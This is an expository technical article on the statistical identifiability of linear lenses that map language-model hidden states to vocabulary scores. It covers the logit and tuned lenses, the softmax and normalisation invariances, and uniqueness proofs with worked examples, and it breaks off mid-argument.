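# Identifiability of learned linear maps from hidden states to vocabulary

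## What is fitted, and what it means to identify it

A large language model takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that might come next. In between, its layers compute long vectors of numbers, called hidden states, that people can't read directly. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such models, often interpret a hidden state by multiplying it by a matrix that yields one score per token in the vocabulary, then looking at the highest-scoring tokens. This kind of map is called a lens. If a lens applied halfway through a model ranks "Paris" highest, a natural interpretation is that the model has already computed "Paris" as its prediction by that point.

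Researchers often use data to fit the matrix that maps hidden states to vocabulary, and other matrices may fit the data equally well. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind at hand would leave only one possible value for it. A matrix that isn't identifiable can still predict the model's output very well, but interpreting the matrix itself can be misleading. For example, someone might take its row for "Paris" as the direction in which the model represents Paris, even though another matrix with the same predictions has a different row for "Paris".

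### From a hidden state to word probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that work on one vector per token position. Each layer adds something to the vector and passes the sum on. Write $h_\ell$ for the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and $d$ for its width, the number of entries it has. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give the update as

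$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell),$$

where $F_\ell$ stands for the contribution of layer $\ell$. (The notation hides one thing that matters later. Through attention, the mechanism that moves information between token positions, $F_\ell$ also depends on the hidden states at earlier positions.) The running vector at one position, followed from the first layer to the last, is the residual stream. Since every layer only adds, the final hidden state $h_L$ equals any earlier hidden state plus the sum of all later contributions.

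Three operations then turn $h_L$ into probabilities. The model first normalises the vector, in one of two common ways. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the $d$ entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta.$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are vectors that the model learned in training, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm drops the mean and the offset $\beta$:

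$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2 + \varepsilon}}.$$

Next comes the unembedding $W_U$, a matrix with one row of length $d$ for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. The inner product of a token's row with the normalised vector is that token's score, or logit, so the full list of logits is $z = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_L)$. Last, the softmax function makes the logits positive and scales them to sum to one:

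$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

With a vocabulary of two tokens and logits of 2 and 0, for example, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12.

### Two forms of fitted map

A lens has to get from an intermediate $h$ to a distribution over the vocabulary, and it can do so with or without the model's own last steps. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, sort the published linear lenses into these two forms. A direct map learns the whole way to the vocabulary:

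$$q(\cdot \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Ah + b), \qquad A \text{ of size } V \times d.$$

A translator learns only a change of coordinates inside the hidden-state space, and leaves the rest to the model's frozen normalisation and unembedding:

$$q(\cdot \mid h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(Lh + b)\big), \qquad L \text{ of size } d \times d.$$

A direct map has many more parameters than a translator. LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, has a vocabulary of $V = 128{,}256$ tokens and a width of $d = 4{,}096$. A direct map for one of its layers has $Vd + V$ free parameters, about 525 million, while a translator has $d^2 + d$, about 16.8 million. The ratio is exactly $V/d$, or about 31.3. Across all 32 layers, the translators total 537 million parameters and the direct maps total 16.8 billion, about twice the size of the model itself.

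A translator's scores always have the form $W_U y$ for some vector $y$, as the model's own logits do, whereas a direct map can produce scores that no final hidden state could. A translator is not fully linear, because the normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on $h$. With RMSNorm, this divisor is the same for every token, so the matrix $W_U\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,L$ and its offset still determine the ranking of tokens, and the divisor affects only the sharpness of the distribution.

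Most researchers who read the residual stream use translators. Belrose and colleagues found that learning a new unembedding for each layer needed considerably more training steps and larger batches than learning a translator, and often ended at a worse perplexity (a measure of how badly a distribution predicts the actual next token). Direct maps are now used mainly in work on attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer. The attention lens, for example, decodes the heads' outputs directly into vocabulary scores.

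### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

The oldest lens has no fitted part. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) applied the final steps of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, width 1,600) directly to its hidden states, skipping the later layers. In the notation above, $L$ is the identity matrix and $b$ is zero. The results were often intelligible. After the words "model with 175", early layers predicted "million" and the last ones predicted a comma, while the actual next word was "billion". In general, the very first layers sometimes gave nonsense, somewhat later ones gave tokens of the right part of speech or register, and from about the middle of the network the top guesses were close to the final ones.

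Applying the unembedding to intermediate hidden states was not guaranteed to work. *interpreting GPT* describes a hypothetical network that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates the hidden state at every layer. The rotations would preserve all the information, but the unembedding would decode the intermediate states into gibberish. The proposed explanation for why this doesn't happen in GPT-2 is that a layer that only adds to its input is unlikely to learn a change of coordinates, and that weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, favours many small steps over a few big ones. This explanation only covers what training tends to produce, and the method worked less well on other models.

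The lens broke down on GPT-Neo, an open family of models in GPT-2's mould, as nostalgebraist found in 2021. Belrose and colleagues added further failures. On BLOOM and on the smallest OPT model, the logit lens often ranked the current input token first in more than half of the layers, where one would expect some plausible continuation. Even where its output looked sensible it was biased. To measure this they averaged the lens's probability for each token over a large body of text, did the same for the model's final probabilities, and compared the two averages by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

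$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p_v \log \frac{p_v}{q_v},$$

which is zero when the distributions agree and grows as $q$ neglects tokens that $p$ favours. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B the figure was 4 to 5 bits. The final outputs of two models of very different size, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, differ on the same measure by 0.0068 bits.

They traced the trouble to two causes, and each suggests its own repair. The logit lens replaces everything that the later layers would add with zero. If those layers add, on average, some vector far from zero, then the final normalisation and unembedding receive an input of a kind they never meet in normal operation; a learned constant $b$ can make up for the missing average. The other cause is drift. The covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how strongly the entries vary and which of them vary together, changes more and more as the distance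 between two layers grows, and a handful of entries with enormous variance make matters worse. A learned matrix $L$ can carry the coordinates of one layer over to those of the last. Put the two together and the result is the tuned lens, one translator per layer, which they fitted by solving

$$\min_{L,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(Lh + b))\big)\Big].$$

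In this formula, $x$ is the text so far, $p(\cdot \mid x)$ is the model's own final distribution, and the average is over token positions in a large corpus. The target is the model's prediction, whether or not it is correct. The corpus therefore needs no labels, and learning things about language that the model doesn't know would not improve the translator's fit.

Each translator started as the identity, so the tuned lens was identical to the logit lens before training. Training ran for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 65 million tokens in total, with a little weight decay. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens, and it was also much less biased where the two were compared for bias. The formula for the fitting problem does not include the starting point, the number of steps or the weight decay, but each can affect which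 matrix training produces.

In 2026 researchers use the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, whose matrix is the average derivative of final-layer states with respect to the intermediate state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, covers all three. For very large models, researchers also use low-rank lenses, which restrict $L$ to the identity plus a matrix of small rank.

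### Observational equivalence and the identified set

The economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the word "identifiability" in 1949. According to *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020), he wanted to distinguish errors due to a finite sample from the limits that would remain with infinitely many observations, and identification concerns only those limits.

The formal definition starts from a family of probability distributions $P_\theta$, one for each value of a parameter $\theta$. Two values $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are observationally equivalent if $P_\theta = P_{\theta'}$, because no data could then distinguish them. The parameter is identifiable if no two different values are observationally equivalent, that is, if the function from $\theta$ to $P_\theta$ is one-to-one. *Identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008), an encyclopaedia entry for economists, extends the definition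 to any function $g(\theta)$, which is identifiable if it takes the same value at any two observationally equivalent values of $\theta$. This extension is useful because data can determine parts of an object that is not identifiable as a whole.

Suppose someone predicts a café's ice-cream sales from the day's temperature, and by oversight enters the temperature twice, once in Celsius and once in Fahrenheit:

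$$\text{sales} = w_C\, C + w_F\, F + c.$$

The coefficients $(w_C, w_F, c) = (2, 0, 10)$ predict 50 sales at 20 °C, which is 68 °F. The coefficients $(0.2, 1, -22)$ predict the same sales at this and every other temperature, because $F = 1.8\,C + 32$, so more records would not help us choose between the two sets. We can still estimate the effect of one more degree Celsius from the records, since it is $w_C + 1.8\,w_F$, which is 2 in both cases. But the larger weight on Fahrenheit in the second set is not evidence that customers respond mainly to Fahrenheit, because the first set fits equally well with a Fahrenheit weight of zero.

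The identified set consists of all parameter values that fit the observable distribution equally well under the given assumptions. For the café, it is the line in the space of three coefficients formed by adding any multiple of $(-1.8, 1, -32)$ to $(2, 0, 10)$. If the set contains one point, the parameter is identifiable. If it contains more, it may still be small enough to be informative. Assumptions can shrink the set without new data, as assuming $w_F = 0$ does here. For this reason, *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) treats identification as relative to the target, the observed distribution and the assumptions. A claim that a map is "identified" is incomplete unless it specifies all three.

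One feature of lenses does not match the textbook definition. In the textbook some true $\theta$ generated the data, and the statistician wants it back. A transformer contains no matrix $L$ leading from layer 12 to the output; it contains twenty or more further layers, which are nonlinear and draw on other token positions. No true translator is waiting to be found. What does exist is the estimand, the quantity that a given fitting procedure would return with unlimited data, and for a tuned lens this is whatever minimises the expected KL divergence. Writing $\theta$ for the pair $(L, b)$, or $(A, b)$ for a direct map, and $q_\theta$ for the resulting lens distribution, the identified set is

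$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot \mid h))\big].$$

The average covers only the support, which is the set of hidden states that the model produces on the data considered. Two maps that give the same word probabilities at every state in the support have the same score, so either both belong to $\Theta^*$ or neither does, even if their matrices differ. Replacing the KL divergence with another objective would generally change $\Theta^*$.

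If a minimum exists, the direct map's word probabilities on the support are an identifiable function of the kind Dufour and Hsiao describe. The expected KL divergence is convex in $A$ and $b$. If two minimising pairs gave different probabilities on some share of the hidden states, the pair halfway between them would score lower than either, which is impossible. Minimising pairs can therefore differ only in ways that leave these probabilities unchanged. This argument does not apply to the translator, because the normalisation makes the objective non-convex.

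### Uniqueness, stability and truth about the model

When a researcher presents a fitted lens and the words it produces, readers can doubt three things, and they can easily take evidence for one as evidence for another.

Identification in the strict sense means uniqueness, that is, $\Theta^*$ contains a single map when data are unlimited and the optimiser is perfect. Much of the question of uniqueness can be answered mathematically, given the form of the map and the support.

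A fitted map is stable if training on a finite sample, with a particular optimiser and a fixed number of steps, would return nearly the same matrix with another random seed or another slice of the corpus. A map can be unique and still be unstable. If one entry of the hidden state varies by only 0.001 around its average, then changing the corresponding weight in $A$ by 10, and adjusting $b$ to match, moves a token's score by about 0.01. Unlimited data would in principle determine that weight, but changing it barely affects the training loss, so in practice its final value depends mostly on the optimiser.

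A further question is whether the directions that the map associates with words play the role in the model's computation that a reader of the lens would expect. Better data and longer training do not answer this, because the training objective does not measure it.

A small model shows how a map can be unique and still be misleading. Its hidden state at some layer has two entries, $h_1$ and $h_2$, each $+1$ or $-1$, with all four combinations equally common. The vocabulary has two words, "yes" and "no", and there is no normalisation. An earlier token position holds a copy of $h_1$, which a later attention layer adds to the second entry of the residual stream. The unembedding ignores the first entry and uses the second as the log-odds of "yes". The final log-odds are therefore $h_1 + h_2$, where the $h_1$ term comes from the copy at the earlier position.

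We now fit log-odds of the form $a_1 h_1 + a_2 h_2 + c$ to the model's output. The four combinations give four equations, whose only solution is $a_1 = a_2 = 1$ and $c = 0$. The fitted map is unique, its KL divergence is zero, and any reasonable sample would return it. At the state $(1, 1)$, the model and the fitted map both give "yes" a probability of 0.88. If we change $h_1$ by hand to $-1$, the fitted map's probability drops to 0.5, but the model's stays at 0.88 because nothing downstream depends on $h_1$. Changing $h_2$ to $-1$ instead lowers both to 0.5. The logit lens, which here would use $h_2$ alone, predicts the output less accurately than the fitted map but better describes how the model uses this hidden state.

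Barez and colleagues warn of this possibility in real networks, where a hidden state can hold information left over from earlier processing that later computation never uses. Gurnee and colleagues, who introduced the Jacobian lens in 2026, make a similar criticism of the tuned lens, arguing that its objective is correlational. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports their finding that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer on prompts where the model must pass through an unspoken intermediate step. If the prompt asks for the capital of the country where a painter was born, one would hope to see the country at the middle layers, but the tuned lens may show the capital instead. The objective rewards this because the minimiser of the KL divergence, even if it is unique, will use anything in the hidden state from which a linear map can guess the answer.

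Two experiments partly answer this complaint. Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the hidden state that most affect the tuned lens's output, erased them one at a time from the hidden states of Pythia 410M at layer 18, and measured how much the model's own output changed. A direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, so the tuned lens depended on directions that mattered to the model. They may still have mattered in different ways, since a direction could represent the country in the model's computation and the capital in the lens. The second experiment, on Pythia 160M, provides some evidence on this. Belrose and colleagues replaced the most influential part of a hidden state with the corresponding part from another text, then compared how the lens's output and the model's output changed. The changes agreed somewhat better for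 the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer, and for both lenses the agreement was weaker in earlier layers.

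## When different maps give exactly the same word probabilities

A direct map can change in two ways without affecting its word probabilities on the support, one due to softmax and one due to the data. For a translator, the changes that preserve these probabilities are different because its output passes through the model's own normalisation.

### Adding a constant to every score

If every logit rises by the same number $k$, each exponential in the softmax formula gains the factor $e^k$, and the factor cancels between numerator and denominator. The constant may differ from one hidden state to the next, as long as it is the same for all tokens at that state. Write $\mathbf{1}$ for the vector of $V$ ones. For any vector $c$ of length $d$ and any number $k$,

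$$(A + \mathbf{1}c^\top)h + (b + k\mathbf{1}) = Ah + b + (c \cdot h + k)\,\mathbf{1},$$

so the pair $(A + \mathbf{1}c^\top,\; b + k\mathbf{1})$ gives the same probabilities as $(A, b)$ at every hidden state, inside the support or outside it.

Adding the same vector $c$ to every row of $A$ leaves the word probabilities unchanged, so no amount of data can identify the row for "Paris" on its own. If $c$ is large enough, all the rows point in nearly the same direction, and someone who compared them by angle would conclude that the model represents every word alike. But the difference between two rows doesn't change. The row for "Paris" minus the row for "London" is the direction in which the log-odds of "Paris" against "London" rise fastest.

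Statisticians meet the same problem in regression with several possible outcomes. *Nuclear penalized multinomial regression with an application to predicting at bat outcomes* (2017) writes out the equivalence for slopes and intercepts together. It also shows that a ridge penalty, which grows with the sum of squared slopes, selects one of the equivalent matrices, the one whose rows average to zero. Subtracting the average row from every row gives the same matrix. The centred row for "Paris" then compares "Paris" with the average token, which is a convention and no more correct than comparing it with "London".

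### Directions in which the hidden states never vary

Let $m$ be the mean of the hidden states over the corpus and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. For any direction $n$, the variance of $n \cdot h$ is $n^\top \Sigma n$. The rank $r$ of $\Sigma$ counts the independent directions in which the hidden states vary. If $r$ is smaller than $d$, there are directions with $\Sigma n = 0$, along which every hidden state in the support has the same coordinate. Now take any $V \times d$ matrix $N$ whose rows all have this property, so that $N\Sigma = 0$. Then $Nh = Nm$ throughout the support, and

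$$(A + N)h + (b - Nm) = Ah + b + N(h - m) = Ah + b.$$

The café with two thermometers is an example, since its pairs of temperatures lie on a line. Unlike the equivalence from the softmax constant, this one holds only on the support, because $N(h - m)$ can be nonzero at other states.

How many entries of $A$ does this leave free? Each of the $V$ rows of $N$ comes from a space of $d - r$ dimensions, which gives $V(d - r)$ free numbers. The softmax constant contributes the $d$ entries of $c$, but vectors $c$ with $\Sigma c = 0$ are already among the changes $N$, and they account for $d - r$ of those $d$ dimensions. The total is

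$$V(d - r) + r$$

out of $Vd$. The remaining $(V - 1)r$ numbers say how the scores of the tokens change relative to one another along each of the $r$ directions that occur.

A model's architecture can create exact gaps in the support. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) describes LayerNorm, without its learned $\gamma$ and $\beta$, as a projection onto the hyperplane orthogonal to the all-ones vector, followed by scaling to length $\sqrt{d}$. A direct map fitted to the output of this step has $r \le d - 1$, and hence at least $V + d - 1$ free entries. Attention heads can leave far more entries free. In LLaMA-3-8B, one head writes to the residual stream through a matrix of rank at most 128. For a direct map fitted to that head's contribution at the full width of 4,096, the data can fix at most 16.4 million of about 525 million entries, leaving about 97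 per cent free. The residual stream has no such built-in limit, though the covariance of $n$ hidden states has rank at most $n - 1$. With a large corpus, the difficulty there is that some directions vary very little.

### An example with three words

Take a vocabulary of "cat", "dog" and "fish", hidden states with two entries, and a corpus on which every hidden state has the form $(s, 2s)$. The states lie on a line, so $r = 1$, and the direction in which they never vary is $(2, -1)$. By the formula above, four of the six entries of $A$ are free. Consider the two maps

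$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A' = A + u\,(2, -1) = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ 3 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad u = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At $(s, 2s)$, $A$ and $A'$ both give the logits $(3s, s, 0)$. Any other $u$ gives the same logits, because $2 \cdot s - 1 \cdot 2s = 0$. But the rows of the two matrices would lead to opposite interpretations of the hidden state's first entry. A larger value favours "cat" over "fish" in $A$ and counts against "cat" in $A'$.

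The maps give different probabilities as soon as the state leaves the line. At $(1, 0)$ their logits differ by $2u$. The first map gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.42 each, while the second gives "dog" 0.94 and "cat" 0.02. In a steering experiment, a researcher adds a chosen vector to the hidden state and lets the remaining layers run. Adding $(0, -2)$ to $(1, 2)$ would reach this state, and the model's output would then show which of the two maps, if either, predicts its behaviour there. Steering along $(1, 2)$ would not help, because the state would stay on the line. The experiment works by enlarging the support, but the model never produced $(1, 0)$ on the corpus, so its output there may be little evidence of how it processes ordinary text.

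Steering vectors have a separate identification problem, which comes from the later layers rather than the support. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of the final logits with respect to the hidden state. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then adding a steering vector $v$ to the hidden state has the same effect on the logits, to first order, as adding $v + v_0$. To test whether different vectors can have the same effect in practice, they steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at a middle layer for five traits, such as formality and politeness. They then added random unit vectors orthogonal to the steering vector and scored the generated text with classifiers. With ten random vectors per trait, the scores moved by an average of 0.119 standard deviations for Llama and 0.131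 for Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a non-negligible change. With fifty, the averages for sentiment on both models and for politeness on Llama were above the threshold, between 0.24 and 0.29.

This is evidence of near-equivalence on coarse scores. A vector $v_0$ orthogonal to $v$ needn't satisfy $Jv_0 = 0$, and a unit-length vector spread over thousands of random coordinates may have little effect simply because it is small. A direction to which the model doesn't respond would be informative for the lens, because if steering "cat" and "dog" off the line left the model's output unchanged, every map in the identified set that predicts a change there would be wrong about the model.

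### When the direct map is unique

A direct map has only these two freedoms. Suppose the target distribution gives every token a positive probability at every state in the support, and $\Sigma$ has full rank $d$. Then a minimiser of the expected KL divergence exists, and any two minimisers differ only by a softmax constant.

Nwaigwe and Rychlik (2020), in *Convergence Rates for Multi-class Logistic Regression Near Minimum*, prove this for a finite sample and a map without a bias. Appending a constant 1 to every hidden state extends the result to maps with a bias. A model with a limited context has only finitely many possible inputs, so the average over the support is also a finite weighted sum, and the following proof covers both this average and the finite sample.

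The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of $p$, and the latter doesn't depend on the map. It is therefore enough to minimise

$$\ell(A, b) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sum_v e^{z_v} - \sum_v p_v z_v\Big], \qquad z = Ah + b.$$

Move away from $(A, b)$ along a straight line, to $(A + tD,\; b + tf)$. At the state $h$ the logits change at the rate $g = Dh + f$. Differentiating twice with respect to $t$ gives

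$$\frac{d^2\ell}{dt^2} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_v q_v g_v^2 - \Big(\sum_v q_v g_v\Big)^2\Big].$$

The bracketed term is the variance of $g_v$ when we draw the token $v$ from the lens distribution $q$. A variance is never negative, so $\ell$ is convex.

For uniqueness, suppose that $(A, b)$ and $(A + D,\; b + f)$ both minimise $\ell$. By convexity the loss is constant on the segment between them, and its second derivative there is zero. Softmax gives every token a positive $q_v$, so the variance can vanish only if all entries of $g$ are equal. For any two tokens $v$ and $w$ this means

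$$(D_v - D_w) \cdot h + (f_v - f_w) = 0$$

at every state in the support, where $D_v$ is the row of $D$ for token $v$. The quantity $(D_v - D_w) \cdot h$ is then constant and has variance zero. Since $\Sigma$ has full rank, only the zero vector has that property, so $D_v = D_w$ and therefore $f_v = f_w$. All rows of $D$ are the same vector and all entries of $f$ the same number, which is the softmax constant.

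For existence, follow any line as $t$ grows. The sum of exponentials is at least as large as its largest term, so the loss at one state is at least

$$t\,\Big(\max_v g_v - \sum_v p_v g_v\Big) + \text{constant}.$$

An average with positive weights lies strictly below the maximum unless all entries are equal. Along every direction except those that add the same constant to all of a state's logits, some state has unequal entries, so the expected loss grows without bound. A convex function that grows without bound in every direction attains a minimum, so the expected loss attains one.

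Setting the first derivatives to zero describes the minimiser by what it reproduces:

$$\mathbb{E}[p - q] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[(p - q)\,h^\top] = 0.$$

Over the corpus, the fitted map gives each token exactly the same average probability as the model does. The bias that Belrose and colleagues measured in the logit lens is therefore zero for a fully trained direct map on its training corpus, but not necessarily for a translator.

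The proof needs both assumptions. If we fitted the map to the words that actually came next, the targets would be zeros and ones. Where a linear map can separate the cases perfectly, doubling $A$ and $b$ always lowers the loss, so no minimum exists. A lens fitted to the model's softmax output avoids this problem because softmax never returns an exact zero. A similar problem can return if the loss leaves out some tokens. To save memory, Pettyjohn and colleagues sometimes compare the two distributions only on the model's $k$ most probable tokens at each position. They do this for translators, whose token rows are frozen. If we trained a direct map this way, a token that never reached the top $k$ would not appear in the loss, so the loss would not constrain any of its row.

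A second theorem by Nwaigwe and Rychlik covers the case without full rank. A minimiser still exists, and all others differ from it only by the matrices $N$ and the softmax constant. Nwaigwe and Rychlik call the free directions "wasted parameters".

Uniqueness is a weak property by itself. The same paper describes a simple case with exactly as many independent samples as coefficients per class. The best map then fits any positive targets perfectly, and a formula gives it directly from their logarithms. For LLaMA-3-8B, 4,097 hidden states in general position would be enough to make the direct map unique with a KL divergence of zero, even if someone had first shuffled the model's predictions among the states.

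### What normalisation leaves free in a translator

A translator's output before normalisation is $y = Lh + b$. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), who introduced RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, point out that multiplying a vector by a positive $\alpha$ also multiplies its root mean square by $\alpha$, so dividing the vector by its root mean square gives the same result. So $(L, b)$ and $(\alpha L, \alpha b)$ give the same word probabilities for every positive $\alpha$. A negative $\alpha$ would reverse the sign of the normalised vector and change the prediction.

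This equivalence is only approximate because the divisor includes a small constant $\varepsilon$. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023), a study of training dynamics, states the general invariance of normalised layers provided $\varepsilon$ is small enough to ignore. If the entries of $y$ have a mean square of 1 and $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-5}$, doubling $L$ and $b$ changes the normalised vector by less than four parts in a million.

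LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, so adding the same number to all $d$ entries of $y$ has no effect, even if that number depends on $h$. Therefore $(L + \mathbf{1}_d c^\top,\; b + k\mathbf{1}_d)$ is equivalent to $(L, b)$, where $\mathbf{1}_d$ is the vector of $d$ ones. *Layer Normalization* (2016) lists both invariances, to rescaling the whole weight matrix and to adding the same vector to every row. Zhang and Sennrich confirm that RMSNorm has only the first. The shift resembles the softmax constant, but it is added across the coordinates of the hidden state rather than across the vocabulary.

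As with the direct map, $L$ is not unique if the hidden states do not vary in every direction. If $N\Sigma = 0$ for a $d \times d$ matrix $N$, then $L + N$ with bias $b - Nm$ gives the same output on the support as $L$ with bias $b$.

| Map | Changes with no effect on the word probabilities | Free numbers in the matrix when $\Sigma$ has rank $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct map | add $c$ to every row; add $N$ with $N\Sigma = 0$ | $V(d-r) + r$ |
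| Translator with RMSNorm | multiply by $\alpha > 0$; add $N$ | $d(d-r) + 1$ |
| Translator with LayerNorm | multiply by $\alpha > 0$; add $c$ to every row; add $N$ | $d(d-r) + r + 1$ |

If the hidden states have full rank, a translator for LLaMA-3-8B, which uses RMSNorm, has one degree of freedom that leaves the word probabilities unchanged, while a direct map has 4,096. The translator has fewer because its unembedding is frozen.

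### Directions that the unembedding cannot see

One might expect a further freedom. Suppose there is a direction $w$ that the unembedding maps to zero, so that $W_U(\gamma \odot w) = 0$. Adding a multiple of $w$ to the translator's output would seem to make no difference. It does make one, because the normalisation comes first. Under RMSNorm and with $\varepsilon$ ignored, the logits become

$$\frac{W_U(\gamma \odot (y + tw))}{\text{RMS}(y + tw)} = \frac{W_U(\gamma \odot y)}{\text{RMS}(y + tw)}.$$

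The numerator stays the same, but the divisor changes. If $w$ is orthogonal to $y$, the divisor grows, which flattens the distribution. This changes the KL divergence but not the ranking of the tokens.

Trained models use this effect. The unembedding of GPT-2 maps 768 entries to 50,257 scores, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that its singular values, which measure how strongly it responds along each of 768 orthogonal directions, drop to almost zero at about the 755th. Certain neurons write almost exclusively into the last dozen or so of these directions, which adds length to the residual stream without directly changing the logits. When *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) raised the activation of one such neuron by hand, the divisor in LayerNorm increased greatly, the order of the tokens stayed largely the same and the entropy of the prediction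 rose. The paper also reports cases in which the entropy fell, so the mechanism in the intact model may be more complicated. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), some learned features in this part of the space shifted the entropy far more than randomly chosen ones did, apparently through RMSNorm, while others had a negligible effect.

Invisible directions do allow one change that leaves the word probabilities exactly the same, but it must preserve the length of $y$. Under RMSNorm, the probabilities depend only on this length and on the part of $y$ orthogonal to the invisible subspace, so we can rotate or reflect the part inside the subspace. If the subspace has one dimension, the only choice is the sign of that part. In GPT-2 the small singular values are not exactly zero, so the probabilities stay only approximately the same. The all-ones direction is different because LayerNorm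 removes it before computing the divisor, which is why the length restriction does not apply to $\mathbf{1}_d c^\top$.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, characterise all next-token predictors that share the same distribution. According to their result, the parts of a text's representation outside a certain subspace contribute nothing to that distribution. This is consistent with the entropy neurons, because the representation in their result is the vector that directly multiplies the token vectors, which comes after normalisation. They also allow the token vectors to change, so their result also covers changes of basis of the whole model. A lens that keeps $W_U$ frozen excludes these changes.

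### How much data fixes a translator

Suppose that two translators, $(L, b)$ and $(L', b')$, give exactly the same word probabilities on the support of a model with RMSNorm. To conclude that they are the same up to scale, we need the differences between the unembedding's token rows to span all $d$ dimensions, which Marconato and colleagues make part of their diversity condition. Equal probabilities mean that the logits are equal up to an additive constant, and under this condition the normalised vectors are equal too. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes the geometry. Normalised vectors lie on a sphere, which the unembedding maps to an ellipsoid in the space of logits. Under the spanning condition, each point of the ellipsoid comes from only one point of the sphere.

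The sphere records the direction of $Lh + b$ and not its length, so exact agreement tells us that

$$L'h + b' = \lambda(h)\,(Lh + b), \qquad \lambda(h) > 0.$$

The factor may vary from state to state, and the question is whether the support forces it to be constant.

A support that merely spans the space does not. Leave out the biases, let $d = 2$, and compare $L = I$ with

$$L' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

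If every hidden state is a positive multiple of $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, the two translators agree on every state, with $\lambda = 1$ on the first axis and $\lambda = 3$ on the second. A single state at $(1, 1)$ would distinguish them, since $L$ maps it to $(1, 1)$ and $L'$ maps it to $(1, 3)$.

The same happens in any number of dimensions. If $L$ is invertible and there are no biases, every hidden state in the support is an eigenvector of $L^{-1}L'$ with eigenvalue $\lambda(h)$. With $d$ independent states $h_1, \dots, h_d$, the eigenvalues can all be different. Now add one more state, $h_0 = \sum_i a_i h_i$, with every $a_i$ different from zero. Applying $L^{-1}L'$ gives

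$$\sum_i a_i \lambda(h_i)\, h_i = \lambda(h_0) \sum_i a_i h_i.$$

Because the $h_i$ are linearly independent, every $\lambda(h_i)$ equals $\lambda(h_0)$, so $L'$ is a multiple of $L$. Thus $d + 1$ well-placed states are enough to determine $L$ up to a scalar multiple, but $d$ are not.

With biases there are $d^2 + d$ unknown numbers, including one free scale, and each state gives only $d - 1$ equations, so at least $d + 3$ states are necessary. It is always sufficient that the support does not lie on a quadric, the set of points where some polynomial of degree two or less is zero. Spheres, planes and pairs of planes are quadrics, and so are the two axes in the last example, where $h_1 h_2 = 0$.

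To see why this condition suffices, write $y = Lh + b$ and $y' = L'h + b'$. Two vectors are parallel when $y'_i y_j - y'_j y_i = 0$ for every pair of coordinates. Each expression is a polynomial of degree at most two in $h$ that vanishes on the support, so if the support lies on no quadric, it vanishes for every $h$. When $L$ is invertible, $y$ takes every value in the space, and $y' = Ky + e$ for some matrix $K$ and vector $e$. Setting the first-degree terms in $y$ to zero gives $e = 0$. Every nonzero vector is then an eigenvector of $K$, which is possible only if $K$ is a multiple of the identity, so $L' = \lambda L$ and $b' = \lambda b$.

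A set of states that isn't contained in any quadric must have at least $(d + 1)(d + 2)/2$ members, or about 8.4 million for a width of 4,096. Belrose and colleagues trained each translator on 65 million tokens, which exceeds this minimum, but the states could still all lie on one quadric.

### Why the best translator may not be unique

Exact agreement on word probabilities is a strong assumption. The identified set could also contain two translators that have the same loss but give different word probabilities. Convexity rules this out for the direct map, but a translator's loss is not convex, which the free scale is enough to prove.

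Write $\theta$ and $\theta'$ for any two translators and $\ell$ for the expected loss, and suppose that $\ell$ were convex. The point halfway between $\alpha\theta$ and $\theta'$ is a multiple of $\theta + \theta'/\alpha$. Since scaling doesn't affect the loss, convexity would give

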